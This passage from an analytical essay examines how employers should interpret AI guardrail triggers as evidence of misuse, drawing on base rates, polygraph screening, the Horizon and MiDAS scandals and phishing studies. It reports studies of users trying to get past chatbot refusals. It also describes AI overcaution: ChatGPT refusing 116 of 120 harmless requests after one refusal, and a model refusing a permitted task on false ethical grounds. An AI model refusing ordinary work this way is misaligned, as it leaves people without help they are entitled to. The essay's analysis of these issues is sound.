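In 2000, Axelsson analyzed software that searches computer records for break-ins. He imagined a small office that produces a million records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it gave a false alarm on one event in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several of the systems whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates between ten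 and 1,000 times his target of one in 100,000, although the best came close to it.

He also saw that the answer depended on what he counted as an event, and he left that problem open. An employer likewise has to choose whether to count prompts, sessions or people.

Axelsson also worried about how false alarms would affect the people reading them. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. In the example of 10,000 employees, 92% of the flags are false. An analyst who gets used to that may also dismiss the nine real flags, leaving guilty employees uninvestigated.

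The polygraph is a closer comparison, because US government agencies have used it to screen their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research supports and calculates the results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
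|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

At the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a vendor's claim that its misuse detector has "99% accuracy".

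The council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never be the basis for a personnel decision. Before Congress banned most workplace polygraph tests, about 400,000 private-sector workers a year suffered after wrongly failing one, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

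Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Employers can more easily check a guardrail trigger, at least when they have kept the prompts and can find out what the employee was working on.

### When a second check helps

Suppose the company sends all 109 flags to an analyst, who looks up each employee's work tickets and asks her manager what she was doing. He confirms the flags of 90% of the guilty employees and wrongly confirms those of 10% of the innocent ones. That leaves about 8 guilty people and 10 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt rises from 8% to about 45%. One more check of the same quality would leave about 7 guilty people and 1 innocent one, raising the probability to 88%.

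This works only if each check is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that whatever misled the guardrail about an innocent employee does not make the next check more likely to go wrong. Work tickets are fairly independent of the guardrail, but an analyst who just rereads the prompt is not, because the words that set off the classifier will probably worry him too. If he confirmed the flags on all 9 guilty people and 80 of the innocent ones, the probability that a confirmed employee was guilty would be only 10%. The file would show that a human had reviewed the case, and a manager could easily give that review too much weight.

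A second AI classifier has the same weakness if its training data resembles the first one's. A risk score that already includes the trigger also has this weakness, because a high score then repeats the original evidence.

### Horizon

Two scandals over automated records, neither of which involved AI guardrails, show what can happen when an institution skips these checks or ignores their results.

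In 1999 the UK Post Office began rolling out Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to its branches. Bugs sometimes caused Horizon to show losses that had never happened. The Post Office treated these losses as real and made the postmasters who ran the branches repay the money. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon data as evidence of theft, fraud or false accounting.

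The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that many hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. The Independent reported that the inquiry's chairman did not rule out "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and 13 suicides. According to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million in redress by that date.

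The errors lasted for years even though people kept pointing them out. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they started using it. Yet the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate", and as long as it did, a postmaster's complaint could not count as evidence against the software. The complaints intensified and members of Parliament took them up, but the Post Office gave way only after about 555 claimants took it to court and won two judgments in 2019.

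### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. MiDAS compared what people had reported when they claimed benefits with what their employers had reported paying them. It spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in January and then lost her job, MiDAS would show her earning $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings.

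MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, which included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. In the claimants' account, summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), the system classed her as having misled the agency on purpose if she gave certain answers or did not reply within ten days. The claimants also said that some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. A later appeal court opinion, available on FindLaw, also states that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

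The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

An investigator had also handled the other 22,589 cases, and the state reversed 44% of those. Human involvement may have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But the investigators had started from the same bad figures as MiDAS, so they were not working independently of it. Partway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of the reversals to averaged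 quarterly wages.

People could appeal, but the claimants said that many learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline had passed, and that the notices didn't explain what they had supposedly done wrong. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, and nobody appealed another 62,784. The agency could have taken the lack of appeals to mean that thousands of people accepted they had been caught. It turned off the automated decisions in August 2015. More than eight years later, the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the final approval of a $20 million settlement.

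### Where the comparison fails

Horizon recorded losses that did not exist, so postmasters were disputing whether any money was missing at all. A guardrail trigger usually records something real, such as a question about exploiting a flaw, and the mistake is in what someone concludes from it. There are exceptions, such as the Fable 5 user whose "hello" caused a fallback, but an employer that has kept the prompt can usually see what set off the guardrail.

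MiDAS is a better match. In most of the cases the state reversed, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The system often detected a real problem but then treated a discrepancy, or silence, as proof of intent. An employer would make the same mistake if it treated Wednesday's spreadsheet as an attempt to steal bank details. But the 85% reversal rate doesn't illustrate the base-rate problem very well, because MiDAS's findings failed mainly due to how it inferred intent and might have failed even if fraud had been common.

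The consequences differ too. An employer can dismiss someone, but it can't usually prosecute her or seize her tax refund. A guardrail trigger also isn't a finding of guilt, so a person has a chance to stop the process. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

In both scandals, errors persisted because the institution treated its own record as more reliable than the people who disputed it, or made the record so hard to dispute that few tried. Errors in interpreting guardrail triggers could persist in the same way, though neither scandal provides an error rate for guardrails.

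### Anthropic's bans and appeals

AI providers publish some figures on their own mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). These figures give at least two possible error rates, since reversals come to about 0.4% of bans and about 11% of appeals.

The 0.4% figure assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct. That assumption is unsafe, since Michigan reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. This doesn't mean Anthropic's bans are wrong nearly as often. But the count of unappealed bans doesn't distinguish people running thousands of fake accounts, who have little reason to appeal, from ordinary users who lose a free account and may simply switch to a competitor.

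The 11% figure has the opposite problem. People who believe they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so appeals are not a representative sample of bans. Anthropic may also turn down some good appeals and grant some bad ones.

The share of successful appeals has also changed a lot. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans and 1,700 reversals from 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported about 4%. The jump to 11% came as bans rose almost eightfold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or reversed one bad batch of bans.

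Even a perfect count of wrongful bans would not tell an employer how likely a flagged employee is to be innocent. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, as well as for misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes acting on accounts as a separate step from running classifiers, so a ban is not the same thing as a trigger. Bayes' rule requires the share of innocent users whom a guardrail flags, and bans are the wrong starting point for estimating it. Anthropic would instead have to take a random sample of all users and have someone independent check which of the innocent ones had set off a guardrail.

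### A closer look or an accusation

A security manager might reply that the risk of false accusation doesn't matter when the possible harm is bad enough, and that it's worth bothering 100 innocent people to find one employee who is trying to make a biological weapon or steal every customer's bank details.

Checking all 109 flags may well be worthwhile. At an hour each, they would take one analyst about three weeks. Suppose each hour costs $50 and catching a data thief saves $500,000. Checking a flag then pays for itself if the employee is more than 0.01% likely to be guilty, and a flagged employee is 8% likely to be.

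But the same calculation would justify investigating all 10,000 employees without any flags, since their average probability of guilt is 0.1%. It ignores the harm to people whose conversations are read and the number of cases an analyst can read attentively. So even a closer look should have a threshold, and should start with the least intrusive check, such as looking for a work ticket.

An accusation needs a much higher probability of guilt than the 8% that the flag alone gives. If the company thinks that wrongly dismissing an innocent employee is ten times as bad as failing to dismiss a guilty one, it should accuse someone only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

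Even when the potential harm is catastrophic, the company can usually prevent it by limiting the employee's access to the dangerous system or data while somebody checks, without deciding that she did anything wrong. The severity of the harm is a good reason to do this quickly, but it doesn't make her more likely to be guilty. The manager could object that catastrophic harm should reverse the ratio. If missing a guilty person is ten times worse than dismissing an innocent one, the threshold for dismissal falls to about 9%, and a single flag almost reaches it. But this assumes that the company has to dismiss her to prevent the harm.

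Temporary limits still hurt innocent people, as the claims handler found when she couldn't share files for a week. The National Research Council described a similar choice for agencies that use the polygraph. They could stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or pay for the investigations needed to find the few real threats among them. An employer that restricts people because of a flag should therefore pay for enough analysts to clear the innocent ones within hours, and record the restriction as a precaution so that it doesn't count against them the next time.

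## What the number of triggers shows

A single guardrail trigger proves little, but five would indicate a pattern if innocent employees in the same job seldom collected that many and each trigger had a separate cause. Often neither condition holds, because heavy users have more chances to trigger a guardrail and one blocked request can lead to several more.

### Exposure

Suppose a guardrail wrongly fires on 0.5% of innocent requests. An employee who makes 2,000 requests a month would average 10 false triggers a month, and one who makes 100 would average one every two months. If the company investigates everyone with at least five triggers in a month, it will investigate the innocent heavy user in about 97% of months and the innocent light user about once in 5,800 months.

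These probabilities come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events to expect when each one is rare and none affects the others. It also shows how far a count should change an analyst's mind. Let f be the number of false triggers an employee would normally have in a month, m the number of extra triggers a deliberate misuser would add, and n the number she actually has. The likelihood ratio is then:

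(1 + m/f)ⁿ × e⁻ᵐ

Suppose deliberate misuse adds five triggers a month to the number expected from normal work, f, and one employee in 1,000 is a misuser. For the light user, f is 0.5, and five triggers in a month have a likelihood ratio of about 1,100, which raises the probability that she is a misuser from 0.1% to about 52%. For the heavy user, f is 10, and the same five triggers have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. They are evidence against misuse, because a misuser with her normal workload would be expected to have about 15.

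The answer depends heavily on m, which employers don't know. A careful misuser might add only one trigger a month. Among heavy users, even 15 triggers would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, so the count could hardly distinguish a careful misuser from other heavy users.

### Comparing people in the same job

Dividing triggers by requests removes the most obvious unfairness. Ten triggers in 2,000 requests is a rate of 0.5%, and three in 100 is a rate of 3%. But rates based on few requests vary widely. If a company has 1,000 innocent light users, about 14 will have three or more triggers in a given month by chance, and they will all appear near the top of a list ranked by rate.

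The number of false triggers to expect depends on what a user's requests are about as well as how many there are. Suppose the guardrail wrongly fires on 5% of requests about security and 0.1% of all others. If 400 of the developer's 2,000 requests are about security, she should expect about 22 false triggers. A colleague who makes 2,000 requests about other things should expect two. If each of them has 20 triggers, that is slightly fewer than expected for the developer but ten times the expected number for her colleague.

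An employer can estimate how many triggers to expect from an employee by looking at people who do the same job with the same model in the same month. The month matters because a provider can retrain a classifier, as Anthropic did twice in the summer of 2026. The method fails for an employee whose job nobody else does, such as a company's only toxicologist. It also misses habits that a whole team shares, such as everyone in claims pasting customers' bank details into the assistant.

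### Why triggers come in clusters

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to multiply the likelihood ratios of several triggers, but each ratio has to take the earlier triggers into account. For example, if 90% of misusers who have had one trigger go on to have a second, and 60% of innocent people who have had one do too, the second trigger has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, however strong the first one was.

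The table starts from odds of 1 to 999 and gives the first trigger a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Number of triggers | Probability of deliberate misuse if each later trigger also has a ratio of 10 | Probability if each later trigger has a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% |

Four independent triggers would reach the company's 91% threshold for an accusation. If the later ones have ratios of 1.5, it would take 19.

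Later triggers are often this weak because blocked text stays in the conversation, as the claims handler's security newsletter did. An employee who accepts the fallback may have one trigger, while a colleague who keeps switching back to the stronger model to finish the same task may have four. If the weaker model's safeguards also block the request, a single message produces two blocks. Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message and try again, and an analyst could mistake the reworded request for an attempt to get round the safeguard.

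An employee's earlier triggers could also make later ones more likely, even in separate conversations. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards by factoring in "account trust signals", and these might include past triggers.

DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, tested how far the effects of one refusal can spread within a conversation. In 30 sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. It also refused to make a new picture of the room, an alternative it had sometimes suggested in earlier trials. DeVilling then asked for pictures of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests. In 10 sessions that began without the photo, it refused none of 40 requests. It agreed to write a mortgage calculator in every session, so the refusals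 were limited to images.

In 26 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT refused all four harmless requests. A log of one of those sessions would show six refusals within minutes, although only the first request clearly broke a rule. Even if a deliberate misuser were always refused all four times, those four refusals together would favor deliberate misuse by a likelihood ratio of only 30/26, or about 1.15.

The study is narrow, since one person ran every session by hand, on one day, with one model in one web interface. The comparison sessions didn't include the photo, so they can't show whether the later refusals came from the earlier refusal or from the photo's presence. DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over about ten minutes, but this finding is weak because the early sessions weren't timed systematically and the refusals in the time analysis add up to 117 instead of 116. Starting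 a new conversation cleared the effect, and DeVilling saw no sign of refusals building up against the account.

Work also produces clusters of triggers. If the developer spends two weeks repairing one flaw, she may ask about exploiting it in 20 separate conversations. The resulting triggers all come from the one repair her manager assigned.

Analysts can correct for much of this by counting all triggers from the same conversation, file or work ticket as one episode. They should still read the entries within each episode, because a thief who tries 12 times to get one customer list past a filter would also count as one episode, and the number of attempts might be the most important thing about it.

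### Accident proneness

Statisticians faced a similar problem in factories a century ago. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined whether the same people have repeated accidents more often than chance would produce. One of its data sets, used as a teaching exercise in *Munitions Example* (Treibergs, 2011), covers 647 women who made high-explosive shells during the First World War. In five weeks, 26 of them had three or more accidents. If they had all faced the same risk, the Poisson distribution would predict about eight.

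The usual explanation was that some people are more prone to accidents than others. *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, by Bates and Neyman, sets out the assumptions that researchers customarily made after Greenwood and Yule. Each person has an underlying accident rate, which differs from person to person, and her actual count varies around that rate as the Poisson distribution predicts. In the Poisson-gamma model, the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. This model predicts more people with no accidents and more people with many than the Poisson distribution does alone.

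The model is useful to an employer because it can estimate one person's underlying rate from her own record and her group's. Suppose developers trigger a guardrail on 0.5% of requests on average, and the spread of their counts suggests moderate differences between them. With suitable gamma parameters, the estimate for one developer is:

estimated rate = (2 + her triggers) ÷ (400 + her requests)

In effect, everyone starts with an imaginary record of two triggers in 400 requests, which matches the group's average of 0.5%. As a person makes more requests, their real record gradually outweighs the imaginary one.

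| Employee | Triggers | Requests | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Light user | 3 | 100 | 3% | 1.0% |
| Heavy user | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the model pulls each person's rate toward the group average, most strongly for people with few requests. The light user with three triggers had twice the heavy user's raw rate, but her estimated rate is lower, since three triggers in 100 requests could easily be due to chance.

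The employer bases the imaginary record on the whole group's counts. If developers' counts vary only a little more than chance predicts, the record might be 20 triggers in 4,000 requests. A developer with three triggers in 100 requests would then get an estimate of 0.56%, barely above the group average of 0.5%. If the counts vary no more than chance predicts, everyone's estimate is the group average, and the employer can infer nothing about a developer from a high count.

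### A trait or a run of circumstances

A high estimated rate does not show what caused it. One woman in the shell factory might have had more accidents because she was careless or because she worked at a worse machine, and the counts would be the same in either case.

The same pattern can arise when everybody starts with an equal risk, if each accident makes the next more likely. A woman who has injured her hand may be clumsier the following week. Nobody can tell from the totals alone whether people differed from the start or earlier accidents led to later ones.

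Records over time can help. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* compares three explanations for why some people have many misfortunes, using two national surveys that followed participants for years. A model in which everyone has the same risk fitted the data poorly, one with fixed differences between people fitted much better, and one in which misfortune raises the risk of further misfortune fitted best. Each additional event in one year was associated with an event rate about 17% higher the next year.

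Guardrail records can contain both processes, since employees differ in their habits and jobs, and blocked text makes further blocks more likely. An analyst can partly separate the two by checking whether the triggers stop when circumstances change. If the developer's triggers stop when she opens a new conversation, the blocked text probably caused them. If they stop when the repair is finished, the project probably caused them. If they continue through several projects at a rate well above that of her peers, they may come from a habit, which could be careless or legitimate.

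Accident researchers never fully settled how much accidents depend on the person involved. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* cites a meta-analysis in which people had repeat injuries more often than chance would predict (odds ratio 1.40). It also cites critics who think earlier studies didn't allow enough for differences in people's underlying risks, which can come from their surroundings.

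A second objection is practical. Cameron reports in *Accident proneness* that reviewers over about 20 years had agreed that accident-prone people contribute little to the total number of accidents, and that better machine design and safety equipment prevent more accidents than singling those people out. Cameron examined a book arguing for identifying such people and found its case weak. The same may be true of guardrails. If 40 people in the claims department set off the data filter because their standard spreadsheet includes a column of bank details, removing the column will prevent more triggers than retraining whoever has the highest count.

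### Repeat phishing clickers

No published study appears to have tracked employees' guardrail triggers over time and then established which of them meant harm. The nearest field evidence comes from phishing tests, in which employers send staff fake scam emails and record who clicks. These tests measure mistakes, since employees have no reason to fall for a scam on purpose. They show how often people with no bad intent build up a record that looks like a pattern.

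Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health who were each due to receive one test email a month for eight months. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The right-hand column below uses the emails' success rates to estimate what would have happened if all employees had been equally easy to fool.

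| Tests failed | Actual share of employees | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | about 64% |
| At least two | 25.9% | about 24% |
| At least three | 9.8% | 5–6% |
| At least four | 3.5% | about 1% |

Failing twice was about as common as expected by chance, so a second failure revealed almost nothing about an employee. Four failures were three or four times as common as expected by chance, so some employees were more likely to fail than others. But nearly 700 people failed four or more tests, including one who failed every test, and presumably none of them wanted to help a scammer.

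For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a large company that sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. About 32% (4,729 people) clicked at least once. Of those, 1,448 clicked at least twice, which is about 31% of the clickers and 10% of all participants. If everyone had been equally likely to click and the emails equally convincing, about 1,050 people would have clicked at least twice.

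Some of the extra repeat clickers were people who had been shown no warnings. The company randomly chose which employees would see a warning above suspicious emails. Those who saw none clicked 3,964 times, while groups of the same size that saw a short or a detailed warning clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. Allowing for this difference raises the number of repeat clickers expected by chance from about 1,050 to about 1,220. So roughly two fifths of the excess over chance came from how the company assigned warnings, not from the employees' characters.

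Even the company's response affected the count. The company sent half the employees to a training page if they fell for a test, and 801 people in that half became repeat clickers, compared with 647 in the other half. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security. Staff who used one specialised program all day also clicked more than office workers or people who rarely used a computer.

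The timing and difficulty of the tests also affect an individual's count. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* by Rozema and Davis (2025), employees of a financial technology company clicked on 7% of easy-to-spot emails and 15% of hard ones. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a 12-month study, new staff made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts during onboarding periods. An employer comparing guardrail counts has the same problem if one team uses a model with broad classifiers, or if one employee started last week.

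People who click on one test email are more likely to click on the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. Staff clicked 20% of the time after clicking on the previous email, compared with 9% after not clicking. Even after a click, they avoided the next email about 80% of the time.

The researchers then tried to separate the effect of clicking from stable differences between employees, which was not possible with the accident totals. They estimate that 85% to 90% of the apparent carry-over from one click to the next may reflect these differences, which include job environment as well as habits. This estimate uses their most cautious figure for the effect of clicking itself, a rise of 1.4 percentage points. With their preferred figure of 7.1 points, the adjustments remove only about 40% of the carry-over.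 The study is therefore good evidence that stable differences exist, but their size is unclear.

The carry-over was also strongest when two emails used similar tactics. In the preferred model, a click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by about 4 percentage points if they shared no tactics and by 11 if they used the same ones. If guardrail triggers follow the same pattern, five triggers over the same kind of file would often come from one specific misunderstanding, which an employer could correct with one explanation.

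A small group of employees does keep failing phishing tests. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and others at another healthcare organisation, where employees who had failed five or more tests in two years received intensive training. Over the next five tests, these employees still failed more often than their colleagues. Many organisations respond more strongly to employees who click repeatedly, according to a survey by CREST, a UK research centre on security threats. Extra attention makes sense for someone with a persistently high failure rate, but the phishing trials give no reason to think that person is acting on purpose.

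### Strikes on Facebook

Social media companies have more experience with deliberate rule-breaking, and at a much larger scale. Facebook gives users a strike when it removes a post for breaking its rules. Its old system moved quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day ban on posting. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, had long raised concerns that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

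In 2023, Meta changed the system so that account restrictions typically begin at the seventh strike. Serious violations, such as child exploitation or terrorist content, still have immediate consequences. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's vice president of content policy, reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, and concludes that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

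The 80% figure can't show that the warnings worked, because Meta did not compare these users with similar people who had received no warning. Many of the warned users might have followed the rules for 60 days anyway, and some may have broken them without Meta noticing. The announcement also doesn't define a low number of strikes. Still, the figure makes it hard to treat one or two strikes as proof of a determined offender.

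Meta has since let users remove a first strike by completing a short lesson, except for the most severe violations. More than 2.1 million Facebook users did so in the first months of 2025. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), nearly half of survey respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. The respondents had chosen to take the lesson and had a reason to present themselves well, so the true shares are probably lower. But their answers correspond to carelessness and false positives, which employers should also expect to cause many first triggers.

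Another reason for patience, according to Bickert, is that long bans made it harder for Meta to spot trends in violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, because users don't accumulate strikes while they can't post. Likewise, an employer that cuts off an employee's AI access after one trigger won't learn whether an explanation would have been enough. If the possible harm is severe, the employer should still limit her access.

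An employer shouldn't reuse Facebook's threshold of seven strikes for guardrail triggers. Facebook issues a strike only after deciding that a post broke a rule, and the user can appeal. A guardrail trigger may involve no violation, so seven raw triggers are much weaker evidence than seven strikes.

### What a count can justify

Suppose the developer has 12 triggers in October. Seven came from one conversation that contained a security newsletter, three from one repair job, and two from unrelated requests. If developers with her workload average 3.5 episodes, her four give an analyst no reason to investigate her. He might help her apply for the verified access that Anthropic offers to security professionals, so that the guardrail stops interrupting her work.

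Her payroll colleague has four triggers in two months, each from a different file. At 100 requests a month and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, she would average one false trigger in that time. An innocent person would have four or more about 2% of the time, so it is reasonable to look at the files and ask her about them. But if the company has 2,000 light users like her, about 38 will reach four by chance in any two months. Asking her might also reveal that her manager's instructions require her to upload the data.

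A count can support a stronger conclusion when a person has confirmed that each episode broke a rule and had a separate cause. The employee must also have received a clear explanation after the earlier episodes and had an approved way to do the work. If she still breaks the rule at several times her peers' rate, ignorance is a poor explanation. The employer could reasonably treat her as persistently breaking the rule, and require training, issue a formal warning or restrict her access.

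Whether she also intended harm is a separate question. An employee who dodges a filter every Friday to meet a deadline could build up a longer record than a thief. In the exposure example, the light user's five triggers gave a 52% probability of deliberate misuse, and a sixth would raise it to 92%, just above the threshold for an accusation. But that result holds only if the triggers have separate causes, misusers add about five a month and one employee in 1,000 is a misuser. If the six triggers came from one confusing template, the 92% figure would be meaningless.

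Low counts can also mislead. Someone stealing data who knows what the filter looks for may trigger it only once, or never. A single trigger is enough to act on if an analyst confirms that an employee tried to send the customer database to a competitor.

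## Reading intent from the sequence and wording of requests

After counting an employee's guardrail triggers, an analyst can read the requests in order and see what the employee did after being stopped. Some patterns in that sequence help distinguish careless from deliberate misuse. Each also has innocent explanations, and a pattern is weak evidence of intent if honest employees in the same position often show it too.

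### What people do after a refusal

Most people who continue a chat after a refusal ask again, so an employee who rewords a blocked request may not be determined to get round the guardrail. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied conversations from two public collections of chats with AI models, keeping only those in which a moderation tool had scored the first request as at least slightly risky. An AI model then sorted the users' next messages, excluding empty ones.

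| What the user did next | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retried, reworded or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalated, for example with manipulation or threats | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Other, including thanks and small talk | 4.3% | 1.9% |

Rewording is therefore weak evidence of intent. If honest employees reworded 58.3% of refused requests, the likelihood ratio for rewording could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.583, or about 1.7, even if every deliberate misuser reworded. In the earlier example of 10,000 employees, that would raise a flagged person's probability of deliberate misuse from 8% to at most 13%. By the same reasoning, the maximum ratio for escalation would be about 5. The true maximum is probably higher, because some people who escalated in these chats presumably wanted forbidden content, so the data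 overstate how often honest users escalate.

These chats did not come from workplaces, and Kireyev warns that the users in both collections lean toward enthusiasts and testers. The percentages also leave out people who gave up. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the logs of one older model, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kireyev attributes this to a group of persistent users, but it is unclear from the nearly 30,000 conversations whether they were determined or deliberately probing.

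People also push back for reasons unrelated to guardrails. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which draws on the same two collections, reports that users tend to give more feedback on unsatisfactory answers than on refusals.

An employee may also reword a request to explain herself. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, many participants felt that the chatbot had misunderstood their intent when it refused, and some wanted it to ask what they meant. At work, an employee might add that her request is for the fraud team. Someone with a harmful purpose might write the same thing, but the analyst can check with the fraud team.

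### Why people test limits

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Of the 351 who remembered a refusal, 231 (about two thirds) had tried to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, or wanting the information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

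The survey can't show how many people had harmful aims, because those three reasons were the standard answers and few people would volunteer a worse one. Someone who said they wanted the information might also have wanted it for a bad purpose. Still, trying to get past a refusal was common enough that an employer should expect to see it from honest staff. Age, gender and technical confidence did not reliably predict who would try, so an employer has little basis for guessing who will from a profile.

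For some people, testing AI models is a hobby. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, including a penetration tester, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most did it mainly out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the harm the models might do. Some made a game of getting a model to suggest crimes or ways to evade tax, and one challenged friends and family to play. Another said he got "trapped for an hour or two" in something he had not meant to try.

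The interviews show that a log full of attempts to get alarming material can result from curiosity, but they don't show how often it does. Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their attempts openly, and they defined the activity partly by its lack of malice. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

Curiosity also doesn't excuse everything. An employee who plays this game with an assistant connected to customer records may expose them without wanting to.

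### Warnings, concealment and matching actions

Continuing after a clear warning is better evidence of intent than rewording after a bare refusal, because the employee can't plausibly say she didn't know the rule. But the warning must have reached her, named the rule and been correct. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes an older model that refused on ethical grounds to collect data from a website, when the real obstacle was its lack of internet access. A programmer who knew her project was allowed would have had good reason to ignore that explanation. Even after a correct warning, the requests may continue because the employee's manager told her to carry on, or because her agent kept going without her.

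Concealment can suggest that a person knows she is doing something wrong. She might delete her chats, switch to a personal account, or split a task between accounts so that nobody sees all of it. But she might also delete chats to keep a health question private, or have separate accounts because she works for two clients, and programmers routinely break large jobs into small requests. Concealment is stronger evidence when it starts just after a warning, takes extra effort and serves no purpose in her work.

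Requests outside a person's job are easy to spot, but it's easy to misread the intent behind them. A payroll clerk who asks how to copy a customer database may be covering for a colleague, studying for a new role or planning a theft. Her job title may also be two years out of date. Her manager can usually clear this up in one conversation.

The best evidence often comes from actions in other systems that match the requests. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tidy a customer list, downloads the full list that evening and emails it to a private address. If 40% of data thieves do this within a week of a flag, and only 1% of honest flagged employees do, the likelihood ratio is 40. The probability that the employee is a deliberate misuser rises from 8% to about 78%.

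That figure depends on comparing her with the right people. If her team is moving customer records to a new supplier and 40% of her honest colleagues on the project send lists outside the company, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 8%. The analyst also needs to rule out a stolen login, which could leave matching records in every system.

### Kelley's three questions

In 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the covariation model, which describes how people can work out whether someone's behaviour comes from the person, from what they are responding to, or from the circumstances. The model uses three kinds of information. Applied to a guardrail record, these are consensus (whether colleagues trigger the guardrail on the same task), distinctiveness (whether this person triggers only this guardrail) and consistency (whether the behaviour persists).

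Suppose an account manager at the insurance company tried to upload a customer list in three different months. Each time, the filter stopped her, and she changed the file and tried again. The table gives two possible sets of answers.

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
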